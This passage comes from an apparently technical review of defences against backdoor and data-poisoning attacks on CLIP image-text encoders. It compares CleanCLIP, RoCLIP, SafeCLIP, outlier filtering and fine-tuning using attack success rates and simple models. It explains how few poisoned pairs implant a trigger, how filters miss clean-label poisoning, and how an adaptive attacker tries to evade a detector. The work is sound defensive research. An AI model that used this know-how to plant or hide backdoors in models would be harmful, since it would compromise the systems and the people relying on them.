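Kuniyilh and Machacy ran no experiments and cite no measurement linking a remaining backdoor to CleanCLIP's supposed pair-level design. Their reference list is also unreliable. They credit CleanCLIP to Zhu, Wang and Zhang, and give the wrong co-authors for *Better Safe than Sorry* and for the study by Li and colleagues on defending contrastive learning. Some of the confusion may be older than the survey, since Xun and colleagues list CleanCLIP among pretraining defences in their introduction, although they describe it correctly later.

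CleanCLIP does not fully remove backdoors, as its attack success rates of 10.46% and 69.87% show. But it already constrains the representation, so these failures are not evidence that pair-level defences leave backdoors behind. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone is a much better test of that claim, and it left the backdoor almost intact.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Any further training changes the embeddings, so "representation-level" has to mean more than that. The useful difference is in what the loss compares. With f as the image encoder and g as the text encoder, a pair-level loss depends on how similar an image x is to a caption t, and a representation-level loss on how similar x is to an altered copy x̃:

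$$\cos(f(x),g(t))\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\cos(f(x),f(\tilde{x}))$$

Suppose two image encoders give identical embeddings for every image without a trigger patch, but one is unaffected by the patch and the other moves the embedding of any image with the patch to "banana". Both have the same pair-level loss on clean pairs, because none of those images contains the patch, so minimising that loss does not favour the encoder without the backdoor. A representation-level loss can favour it, but only if some of the altered copies of the images resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor. Random crops and colour changes may not produce such copies.

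Real fine-tuning also changes the weights in ways that aren't needed to reduce the loss, and a backdoor can fade as a side effect. When Xun and colleagues fine-tuned on clean pairs with no special defence, the ASR of an image-warping trigger fell from 91.83% to 0.57%. After the same fine-tuning, the ASR was still 62.14% for the patch and 96.22% for BadCLIP. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these cases applies.

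These objections do not apply to pair-level defences that act before training. If a developer deletes every poisoned pair first, the encoder never learns the backdoor and needs no repair. The deletion has to be nearly complete, though, because fewer than a hundred poisoned pairs can be enough to implant one.

### The signal a defence uses and what it changes

Researchers have grouped defences in several other ways. Huang and colleagues group them by task into trigger recovery, detection of backdoored models, robust training and detection of poisoned samples. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) groups them by stage, from pretraining to use. Xun and colleagues group them by whether the defender has the poisoned dataset or only the finished model. These groupings show which methods a developer can use in a given situation, but all three put CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP close together. Grouping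 defences by the signal they rely on and by what they change shows more clearly how the two differ.

Defences commonly use the similarity between an image and its caption, which should be low for an image of a dog with a caption about bananas. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier filter that scores pairs with CLIP and drops those with the lowest similarity, which requires a clean CLIP model and a good threshold. They also describe RoCLIP, which matches each image with the most similar caption in a random pool, so the dog image is likely to get a caption about dogs. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) introduced OTCCLIP, which also assigns new captions but compares detailed features of the image and the text instead of one embedding for each.

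The meaning of the score depends on the model that produces it. A clean model gives the poisoned pair a low score, but once a model has learned the trigger, the patch brings the dog image close to the banana caption and the pair scores high. So Bansal and colleagues looked for the lowest scores with a clean CLIP and the highest with a model being trained on poisoned data. At some point while a model is learning the trigger, the scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap. Yang and colleagues found that with 0.01% poisoned data, poisoned and clean pairs were inseparable after one pass of ordinary training. Their defence, SafeCLIP, therefore begins with a few passes of unimodal training, which keep the dog image near other dog images before the model has had much chance to link it to the wrong caption.

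Defences can also examine the neighbourhood of an embedding. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's representation space, so they treat isolated images as suspect. But Yang and colleagues note that in unimodal training with a high poisoning rate, images that share a patch cluster tightly together. The difference may be partly due to the poisoning rate, since Huang and colleagues studied rates as low as 0.01%, at which a triggered image has far fewer similar images to cluster with.

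The remaining signal is sensitivity to perturbation, or how far an embedding moves when the image is altered. Defenders can measure it without access to the poisoned data. CleanCLIP's unimodal loss penalises movement under ordinary random alterations. Wang and colleagues' method, GARD, instead searches for the alterations that move the embedding furthest and trains the encoder to undo the movement.

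A defence can respond to any of these signals by changing the data, the loss on pairs, the placement of embeddings, or the handling of inputs when the model is in use. Huang and colleagues mention an input-handling method that checks each incoming image using contrasting texts, a technique called contrastive prompting. The table also lists each defence's stage, because CleanCLIP's loss worked in fine-tuning but mostly failed in pretraining.

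| Defence | Stage | Signal | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-similarity filter | Before fine-tuning | Caption match, scored by a clean CLIP | Data (drops pairs) |
| RoCLIP | Pretraining | Caption match within a random pool | Data (assigns new captions) |
| OTCCLIP | Pretraining | Caption match between detailed features | Data (assigns new captions) and placement of embeddings |
| SafeCLIP | Pretraining | Caption match after unimodal training | Loss on pairs (only for pairs it trusts) and placement of embeddings |
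| Outlier detection (Huang and colleagues) | Before retraining | Neighbourhood of the embedding | Data (deletes pairs) |
| CleanCLIP | Fine-tuning | Sensitivity to ordinary alterations | Placement of embeddings |
| CleanerCLIP | Fine-tuning | The same, plus match with true and false captions | Placement of embeddings and loss on pairs |
| GARD | Fine-tuning | Sensitivity to the most disruptive alterations | Placement of embeddings |
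| Contrastive prompting | Use | Match with contrasting texts | Handling of inputs |

The three fine-tuning methods also keep CLIP's ordinary loss on clean pairs, to preserve the link between images and text.

Several defences are not purely pair-level or representation-level. Outlier detection, for example, uses embeddings to choose which pairs to delete. It doesn't change the encoder that produced the embeddings, so if that encoder has the backdoor, the developer must train a new one on the cleaned data.

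SafeCLIP splits the data by how well each image matches its caption and applies CLIP's loss only to the pairs that match well. For the other pairs, it applies a unimodal loss to the images and captions separately. Bansal and colleagues added the same kind of loss to pretraining and it failed, but they still applied CLIP's loss to every pair, including the poisoned ones. In SafeCLIP, the encoder can still learn what dogs look like from a poorly matched pair without learning to match a dog image to a banana caption. Kuniyilh and Machacy's description of CleanCLIP would fit SafeCLIP much better, except that SafeCLIP withholds CLIP's loss from pairs with low similarity, not high.

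*Semantic Shield* (2024) is harder to classify. Before training, it uses a language model to list concepts that go with each caption, such as an action or "four-legged animal". It then trains the encoder to align image patches with these concepts. This constrains the embedding in more detail than CLIP's loss does, but this part of the method is still pair-level by the definition above, because the concepts come from the caption and a false caption produces a false list.

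Some methods leave the model unchanged. DECREE, which Wang and colleagues mention, detects a compromised encoder but does not repair it. Contrastive prompting can stop a triggered image when the model is used, but it does not weaken the backdoor in the encoder, so anyone who reuses the encoder without this check is exposed.

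## Filtering and re-pairing the training data

Deleting the poisoned pairs before training, or giving their images different captions, can keep the encoder from learning the trigger, but only if very few poisoned pairs remain.

### How much a filter can miss

Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to CLIP and flagged the 10,000 pairs that a clean CLIP scored as the worst matches. They caught 64.66% of the 1,500 poisoned pairs, each an image with a patch and a false caption, and missed about 530. In another run, 75 poisoned pairs had been enough to create a strong backdoor.

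If an attacker plants M poisoned pairs and a filter has recall r, then (1 − r)M of them remain. To leave fewer than m, the filter needs

$$r>1-\frac{m}{M}$$

With M = 1,500 and m = 75, the recall has to exceed 95%. It has to be higher still if the attacker plants more:

| Poisoned pairs planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 75 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 75% |
| 1,500 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% |
| 40,000 | 99.8% |

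The last row corresponds to 0.01% of CLIP's 400 million pairs. It assumes that 75 pairs would still matter in a dataset of that size, which is doubtful, since Carlini and Terzis saw the effect of 75 pairs weaken in datasets of more than a million pairs. The table is too lenient in another respect. Seventy-five is the smallest number that Bansal and colleagues tried, and the attack still nearly always worked, so a filter that left 74 pairs would probably fail too. The backdoor must disappear at some lower number, which Bansal and colleagues didn't find.

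The same detector did no better than chance against clean-label poisoning. It found 3 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs, while a random sample of 10,000 pairs would have contained about 5. The captions in these pairs are correct, so a filter based on caption match has no mismatch to detect.

A developer can raise the recall by flagging more pairs, but this also discards more clean data. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, measured the cost in what they call a cheating experiment. They trained a model for one pass over a million pairs, some of them poisoned, and scored the pairs with it. Because they knew which pairs were poisoned, they could set the threshold to catch a fixed share. These are the shares of clean pairs that they lost:

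| Poisoned pairs caught | 0.005% of data poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15.7% | 44.3% | 98.3% |
| 85% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 38.1% | 87.7% | 99.55% |

They retrained only in the two cases where the filter removed the least clean data, less than 30%. In this targeted attack, the attacker puts false captions on copies of a chosen image so that the model misreads it. The attack still succeeded on more than half of the chosen images, down from 93.75%. The attacker had planted about 50 false captions per image, and the roughly a dozen or fewer that remained after filtering were enough.

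How well filtering works depends heavily on the model that scores the pairs. Bansal and colleagues caught 65% of their poisoned pairs while flagging only 0.33% of the data, probably because they scored the pairs with a clean CLIP rather than one already learning the attack. But a developer who has a trustworthy CLIP has less need to train another.

### Giving images new captions

RoCLIP, the method that Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman proposed in the same paper, keeps every image and changes the captions. During training it maintains a pool of caption embeddings, about 2% of the size of the dataset, and continually replaces the oldest with new ones. In every third pass over the data, it disregards each image's own caption and trains the image towards the closest caption in the pool:

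$$\text{new caption for image } i=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\|z_i-p\|$$

Here z_i is the embedding of the image and 𝒫 is the pool. In the other passes, RoCLIP uses CLIP's ordinary loss. Throughout training, it also alters the images and captions, for example by cropping or recolouring the images and replacing words in the captions with synonyms.

Re-matching does little harm to a clean photograph of a dog on a beach, because the pool probably contains another caption about a dog. A dog image with a patch and a banana caption should also receive a caption about dogs, as long as the encoder still represents the image by the dog rather than the patch. But once the encoder has learned the trigger, the closest caption is about bananas, and re-matching would reinforce the backdoor. RoCLIP therefore needs to re-match captions early and often. Yang and colleagues stopped training after 24 passes,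 partly because further training made the model easier to poison.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the encoder learns a poisoned pair. The RoCLIP paper relies on the observation that, early in training, the similarity between image and caption grows more slowly for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. Bansal and colleagues saw it grow much faster for poisoned pairs. The different attacks may explain this, since the RoCLIP example paired an image of a deer with 15 false captions, while Bansal and colleagues used 300 pairs with a trigger. A slow start followed by a steep rise would also fit both observations.

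On a million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the ASR of a patch from 78% to 0% and that of the targeted attack from 93.75% to 12.5%. Re-matching in every second pass brought the targeted attack to 0% as well. A smaller experiment, on 100,000 pairs, tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training | ASR, patch | ASR, targeted attack | Linear probe on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
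| With alterations only | 0.33% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| With re-matching only | 0.67% | 0% | 60.1% |
| With both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The alterations alone almost eliminated the patch backdoor, possibly because the patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop often removes it. RoCLIP's success against patches is therefore weak evidence that re-matching works, and the targeted attack is a better test of it.

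Re-matching also lowers the model's accuracy. With re-matching in every second pass, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%. Yang and colleagues later compared RoCLIP with SafeCLIP on 3 million pairs. The RoCLIP model reached 5.8% on ImageNet, compared with 19.4% for an ordinary CLIP model. They trained the RoCLIP model for half as many passes, which may explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues found a smaller loss, from about 17% to between 12% and 13% against most triggers.

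Some of the damage comes from bad matches, which OTCCLIP's more detailed comparison of image and caption is meant to reduce. It relies on the optimal transport distance, whose general form is

$$d=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

where C_ij is the cost of matching part i of the image with word j, which is low if the two are alike, and T_ij is how much of part i goes to word j. The plan T has to use up every part and every word, so a caption is close to an image only if most of its words have a counterpart there. A small patch occupies only a few of the parts, which should limit its influence on the match. A trigger that covers the whole picture, such as faint noise, affects every part, so the finer comparison offers less protection against it.

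### Deciding which captions to trust

SafeCLIP leaves the captions unchanged and withholds CLIP's loss from suspect pairs. Yang and colleagues train the model from scratch in four steps.

1. For five passes, they train the image and text encoders separately with a unimodal loss. Ordinary unimodal training could pull images with the same patch together. To avoid this, they train each altered image towards the original's nearest neighbour in a random pool of images, instead of towards the original.
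2. They apply CLIP's loss to all pairs for one pass at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links images to text just enough for the similarity scores to be informative.
3. They fit a mixture model to the scores, which treats them as coming from two overlapping bell curves, and calculate how likely each pair is to belong to the higher one. Pairs above 90% form the safe set, and the rest are risky.
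4. They continue with CLIP's loss on the safe pairs and the unimodal loss on the risky ones. After each pass they score the pairs again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

For a pair with score s, the probability in the third step is

$$p(s)=\frac{\pi_h\,N(s;\mu_h,\sigma_h)}{\pi_h\,N(s;\mu_h,\sigma_h)+\pi_l\,N(s;\mu_l,\sigma_l)}$$

where N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, π is the share of pairs under that curve, and h and l stand for the higher and the lower curve. Suppose the curves are equally large, with means of 0.3 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A pair with a score of 0.25 has a probability of 98% and is safe. At 0.22 the probability is 83%, so the pair is risky, even though it more likely belongs with the good matches.

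The 90% threshold is deliberately strict. In a dataset of a million pairs with 0.05% poisoned, the safe set at first contained only 11.4% of the data and, on average, less than one poisoned pair. Lowering the threshold to 50% would have let in 45% of the data but made the safe set's poisoning rate about 17 times as high.

The second step was sensitive to the number of training passes. After one pass with CLIP's loss at a low learning rate, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs got into the safe set. Without that pass, 12.28% got in, because the scores did little to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. With two passes, 6.8% got in, because the model had begun to learn the false captions.

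In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, with five attacks on four datasets, the ASR after SafeCLIP was almost always 0% and at most 5%, for a trigger blended into the whole image. Accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary training, and the method lengthened training by about 30%. They put its limit at a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, where the warm-up no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. However, the only ASR they report at this rate is 0%, for a patch trigger in a dataset of 80,000 pairs.

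### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues look for poisoned images by their position in the representation space, without asking whether the caption fits. They first train CLIP on the untrusted data in the ordinary way, so this model learns any backdoor in the data. Then they compare each image's embedding with a random batch of image and text embeddings and calculate how isolated it is. One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF):

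$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here q is the image under test, NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and k-dist is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. If the image and its neighbours all have a k-dist of 0.5, the score is 1. If the image's k-dist is 1.0 and its neighbours' are still 0.5, the score is 2, which marks the image as a likely outlier. The score divides by the neighbours' distances so that an unusual but harmless image in a sparse region of the space doesn't count as suspicious.

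A poisoned image gets a high score because the encoder places it near other images with the trigger, far from images with similar content. When such images are rare, a random batch seldom contains a second one. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 images in a batch of 1,024 are all clean is

$$0.9999^{1023}\approx 0.90$$

The nearest neighbours of the poisoned image are then clean items some distance away, which have close neighbours of their own.

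This explanation is incomplete. Huang and colleagues ran the detector on batches of 2,048, which contain about 20 poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 1%. Detection was perfect at that rate, even though all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could also be poisoned, which would be expected to lower the scores. Detection was nearly perfect at 5% and broke down only at 10%, and raising k to 256 fixed that. Perhaps poisoned images are more loosely packed than clean ones even when there are many of them, although Li and colleagues found the reverse in encoders trained on images alone.

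Huang and colleagues measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The last column below gives a more practical measure, the number of clean images the developer would have to discard to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Encoder and attack | Share poisoned | ASR | AUC, SafeCLIP's detector | AUC, SLOF | Clean images flagged by SLOF at 95% recall |
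|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 0.01% | 100% | 83.42% | 99.86% | 0.25% |
| ResNet-50, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 46.93% | 97.10% | 11.23% |
| ViT-B/16, patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 85.88% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| ViT-B/16, clean-label | 0.07% | 19.0% | 44.24% | 71.48% | 79.08% |

SafeCLIP's detector does slightly worse than random guessing on clean-label poisoning, for the same reason as Bansal and colleagues' detector. The AUC is a slightly harsh measure, though, because it depends on the ranking of the whole dataset, while SafeCLIP only needs the top-ranked pairs to be clean.

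Even with an AUC of 96.42%, catching 95% of the poisoned images on ViT-B/16 means discarding nearly a quarter of the clean ones. The plain distance to the 16th neighbour often worked better than SLOF on this encoder. For the patch, using this distance cut the share of clean images lost to 6.23%.

The low detection score for clean-label poisoning on ViT-B/16 (71.48%) may be due to the attack mostly failing there, which would leave the poisoned images close to other banana images in the encoder's representation. But a weak backdoor can still be easy to detect. A trigger that warps the image had an ASR of only 12.2% on ViT-B/16 and an AUC of 96.59%. A low score from an encoder that didn't learn the trigger also doesn't make the data safe, because clean-label poisoning at the same rate produced an ASR of 95% on ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest running the detection with ResNet-50 and then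 training any encoder on the cleaned data.

Results were somewhat weaker on other datasets. With ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC for the patch was 99.50% on CC12M, a web dataset of about 12 million pairs, and 93.74% on RedCaps, which comes from Reddit. For clean-label poisoning, it was between 89% and 90% on both.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and controls the training process. This attacker added the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the loss to make those images less isolated. The detector's AUC instead rose to 100%. They suggest that the attacker can only make an image look normal relative to one batch, and would have to do so for every possible batch to evade detection. A trigger such as BadCLIP's, which places poisoned images among genuine images of the target, would be a stronger test.

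### Retraining on what is left

Detection is only half of the defence. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model from scratch on the rest. For this they used DAO, a variant of SLOF that raises each ratio to a power reflecting how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. With a power of 3, a ratio of 2 becomes 8. The two scores performed almost identically on ResNet-50. The table gives the ASR after retraining, next to their own tests of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP:

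| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filtering and retraining | The same with a unimodal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour effect | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Blended picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
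| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Targeted attack on one image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Filtering and retraining brought the ASR below 1% for seven of the nine attacks Huang and colleagues tried, including a periodic pattern that the table omits. For the patch, removing 1% of the data was enough. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point, partly because much of the discarded data was useless, such as placeholders for unavailable images that were still paired with the original captions. Huang and colleagues also found an accidental backdoor among the most isolated images.

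Detection quality doesn't predict these results well. For the colour effect, catching 95% of the poisoned images would have removed only 0.27% of the clean ones, so a 10% cut must have removed nearly all the poisoned images, yet the ASR was still 9.6%. For clean-label poisoning, the 10% cut should have caught slightly less than 95% of about 1,600 poisoned pairs, leaving more than 80, yet the ASR was 0.0%. So the figure of 75 pairs from Bansal and colleagues' experiment doesn't apply to every attack, and an attacker who keeps the captions correct probably needs more. A model that had never seen the colour trigger might also mistake some tinted photographs for bananas. Without testing such a model, one can't tell how much of the 9.6% is due to the backdoor.

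Huang and colleagues' figures for SafeCLIP are hard to reconcile with those of its developers, who reported an ASR of 0.3% for a blended trigger on the same dataset and 0% for the targeted attack. Huang and colleagues used larger batches, fewer passes and different poisoning rates, but it isn't obvious that these differences would raise the ASR from 0% to 100%. Each team was comparing its own method with a rival's, so a test by a third team would be useful.

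All of these successes required training a model from scratch, because filtering the data does not change a model that has already learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues' detection takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, but each training run takes about 100 GPU-hours, even on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download. Training twice is a serious obstacle for a dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs, so SafeCLIP's 30% overhead looks more attractive if its protection holds up.

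Data used to fine-tune a clean model also needs filtering. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the published CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 94.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. A developer who still has the clean model can filter the new pairs and repeat the fine-tuning. Someone who downloaded only the poisoned version has to change the encoder itself, for instance by fine-tuning it on clean data.

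## Fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean data

A user who downloads a backdoored encoder can try to remove the backdoor by continuing its training on clean image-caption pairs, which don't contain the trigger. This usually fails with CLIP's own loss alone, but often works when a unimodal loss is added, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

### Why clean pairs need not erase the trigger

A toy encoder makes the difficulty clear. Let a vector s describe the ordinary content of an image, and let the number t be 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The encoder is linear and has separate weights for the two:

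$$z=A s+t\,b$$

The matrix A turns the content into an embedding, and the trigger adds the vector b to that embedding. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, one for dogs and one for bananas. A clean photograph of a dog has the embedding (1, 0), and training on poisoned pairs has made b equal to (0, 3). Adding the trigger to the photograph moves its embedding to (1, 3). The new embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the banana direction and 0.32 with the dog direction, so the model labels the photograph "banana".

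Fine-tuning changes b according to the gradient of the loss L:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

If no training image contains the trigger, every t_i is zero, so the sum is zero and b stays at (0, 3) however long training lasts. This holds for any form of L, including CLIP's loss, a unimodal loss and a classifier's loss. It also holds when the embeddings are scaled to length 1, as in CLIP.

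Some optimisers shrink all weights a little at every step, even those without a gradient. Bansal and colleagues used one of these, AdamW, in CleanCLIP. With their learning rate of 0.00001, about 15,600 steps and a decay setting of, say, 0.1, this shrinkage would shorten b by less than 2%.

The backdoor could still weaken while b stays the same. If A grew until the clean dog had the embedding (4, 0), the patched dog would be at (4, 3) and the model would label it correctly. But a longer embedding doesn't lower the loss on clean images, because CLIP scales every embedding to length 1. The text encoder could also move the banana caption to a new direction, and A could move clean banana images with it, so that b no longer pointed at any caption. Moving both together wouldn't change CLIP's loss, so it could happen only by chance.

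### CleanCLIP's two losses, separately and together

CleanCLIP adds a unimodal self-supervised loss to CLIP's loss on pairs. With I_j and T_j as the embeddings of the j-th image and caption, and a tilde marking the embedding of an altered copy, the unimodal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

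The first fraction rewards the image encoder for placing an image near its own altered copy and away from the copies of other images. The second does the same for captions. Bansal and colleagues altered the images with AutoAugment, a set of recipes that combine geometric and colour changes, and the captions with small random edits to the words.

They fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions, or 3.3% of the pretraining data, for ten passes and gave the two losses equal weight. To find out what each loss contributed, they also ran each one alone. These are the attack success rates for four backdoors, each of which they had planted with 1,500 poisoned pairs:

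| Trigger | Before | Pair loss only | Unimodal loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.46% |
| Faint noise | 99.45% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Warping | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Patch, correct captions | 83.58% | 70.12% | 0.9% | 11.08% |
| *Clean accuracy (range)* | 18.3–19.3% | 17.8–18.5% | 11.1–13.4% | 18.1–19.0% |

Fine-tuning with the pair loss alone preserved the model's accuracy but left the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning with the unimodal loss alone nearly eliminated the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 19% to 13% for the patch trigger. Combining the two losses preserved accuracy and kept most of the reduction in the backdoor.

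The toy encoder accounts for the result of the pair loss, but there is also a simpler reason. The 100,000 pairs came from the pretraining data, so the encoders had already seen them up to 64 times. CLIP's loss on these pairs was probably already low, so training on them again would have barely changed the weights.

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, repeated the comparison with many learning rates and measured the model after every pass. They found that the pair loss alone can lower the ASR, but only with a significant loss of accuracy. No learning rate would change b in the toy encoder, but a real network has no separate weights for the trigger. The filters that respond to a patch also respond to ordinary edges and textures, so changing them for clean images also changes the response to the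 patch.

### Why the unimodal loss works

Fine-tuning with the unimodal loss reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.94% to 0.9%, so the toy encoder's prediction is completely wrong in this case. It predicts that b will not change, because neither a clean image nor its altered copy contains the trigger.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this to learning about images and text independently, which they argue breaks the false link between the trigger and the target. Because accuracy fell, they also suggest that the model forgot how images and captions go together and lost the link to the target too.

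Forgetting can't fully explain the backdoor's removal. After fine-tuning with the unimodal loss alone, the model kept about two-thirds of its clean accuracy, but the ASR almost disappeared. CleanCLIP kept almost all of the accuracy and still removed most of the backdoor. It also lowered the ASR of a linear probe, which uses no captions.

The other explanation describes the outcome without giving a mechanism. If no training image contains the trigger, something else has to change the encoder's response to it. One possibility is that an altered copy activates the trigger's weights slightly, because strong contrast or a distorted texture has something in common with a patch of random pixels. In the toy encoder, the altered copy would then have t = ε, a small number, instead of 0. If the alteration changes nothing else, the squared distance between the image and its copy is ε²‖b‖², and a training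 step with learning rate η that reduces this distance changes b as follows:

$$b\;\leftarrow\;(1-2\eta\,\varepsilon^{2})\,b$$

Now b does shrink, at a speed that depends on the square of ε. If the copies activate the trigger's weights at a tenth of full strength, erasing the trigger takes a hundred times as many steps as with copies that contain the trigger itself. The pair loss in CleanCLIP compares captions with unaltered images, so it wouldn't have this effect.

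If this is right, CleanCLIP should fail on triggers that don't resemble the alterations. *Perturb and Recover* (2026), which proposes another way to clean CLIP models, provides some support. It reports that simple structured triggers such as stripes, triangles and overlaid text easily defeat defences that rely on altered copies, including CleanCLIP and RoCLIP. The triggers in the table above (a patch of random pixels, noise and a distortion) are plausibly closer to what random alterations produce. But triggers can differ in other ways, so a direct test would have to vary the alterations while keeping the trigger fixed.

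A second possibility is that the unimodal loss disturbs the weights in general. A model trained only on pairs has never been trained on this loss, so the gradients are large at first and the weights move a long way. That would damage the ordinary links between images and text as well as the backdoor. The pair loss could then restore the ordinary links, because clean pairs train them, but nothing in the data would restore the link between trigger and target. This fits the table well, since the unimodal loss alone damages both accuracy and the backdoor, and adding the pair loss restores only the accuracy.

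The two explanations could both be true. Bansal and colleagues also varied the weight of the unimodal loss between 0.5 and 8 for the noise trigger. Higher weights lowered the ASR and changed clean accuracy little. Both explanations predict this drop in ASR, so the result doesn't help to choose between them.

### The amount and source of the clean data

More clean data made CleanCLIP more effective on average, though not for every trigger:

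| Clean pairs | ASR, patch | ASR, faint noise | ASR, warping | ASR, patch with correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.00% | 5.9% | 0.16% | 27.52% |
| 50,000 | 50.32% | 1.74% | 0.02% | 20.28% |
| 100,000 | 10.46% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

(For the noise trigger with 100,000 pairs, the paper gives 7.2% here and 9.8% in its main results.)

Bansal and colleagues conclude that backdoors triggered by visible patches are much harder to remove than those triggered by noise or warping, even though people can spot the patches more easily. Their evidence for this is good, but the effect of data size is less certain. If they kept to their default of ten passes, a tenfold increase in data also meant ten times as many training steps, about 15,600 instead of 1,560. Ten times as many passes over the small set might have worked as well. Chance variation between runs may also be large, since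 going from 10,000 to 50,000 pairs hardly helped against the patch, while the next increase cut the ASR by 40 points.

The source of the clean data affected the results in a way that is hard to predict. Two tests replaced the original clean pairs with 100,000 from another collection of captioned photographs, either MSCOCO or SBU Captions. With MSCOCO, the ASR was 29.31% for the patch and 0% for the noise trigger. With SBU Captions, it was 2.5% for the patch and 19.74% for the noise trigger. Clean accuracy fell to about 15% with either dataset. A user who had only one of these datasets and didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which result to expect.

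The number of poisoned pairs also affected how well CleanCLIP worked. With a weight of 8 on the unimodal loss, it reduced the ASR to 2.38% for a backdoor from 75 poisoned pairs, 3.66% for one from 300 and 7.7% for one from 1,500. All three had an ASR of at least 95% before the repair, so backdoors with similar ASRs can differ in how easily they are removed. When the 1,500 poisoned pairs were part of a dataset of 500,000 instead of 3 million, the ASR after the repair was 24.66%. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the higher share of poisoned data, although a model trained on less clean data may also have weaker ordinary features for the repair to build on.

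They also poisoned the published CLIP model by fine-tuning it, then tested the method on it. This model is far more useful than one trained on 3 million pairs. With 250,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57% and the ASR from 94.6% to 17%, so about one triggered image in six was still classified as a banana.

### Fine-tuning with labels

Fine-tuning on labelled images worked better than any other method that Bansal and colleagues tried. They trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet training images, 50 for each category. The attack success rate fell to 0% for three of the four triggers and to 0.17% for the clean-label patch, and accuracy on clean images was about 41%.

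The toy encoder again predicts no change in b, because the labelled images don't contain the trigger. The labels alone don't explain why fine-tuning succeeded either, since a linear probe trained with labels on the unchanged poisoned encoder still had a high ASR. It worked because fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights, which the researchers did with a learning rate ten times as high as CleanCLIP's.

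With only 5,000 labelled images, five per category, the attack success rate was also 0%, but accuracy was below 13%. The ordinary features didn't recover as they had with 50,000 images. The researchers suggest that the encoder forgot much of its pretraining even in this short run. This supports the idea that moving the weights far enough weakens a backdoor, whatever the reason for moving them.

An ASR near zero means the new classifier almost never labels triggered images "banana". It could still mislabel them as something else, and the paper doesn't give the classifier's accuracy on triggered images. The method also gives up zero-shot classification, CLIP's main advantage, because training on a fixed list of categories doesn't keep the image encoder aligned with the text encoder. It suits a user who needs a classifier and has labels for it, but it can't replace CleanCLIP for someone who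 wants to keep that ability.

### When pretraining already used the unimodal loss

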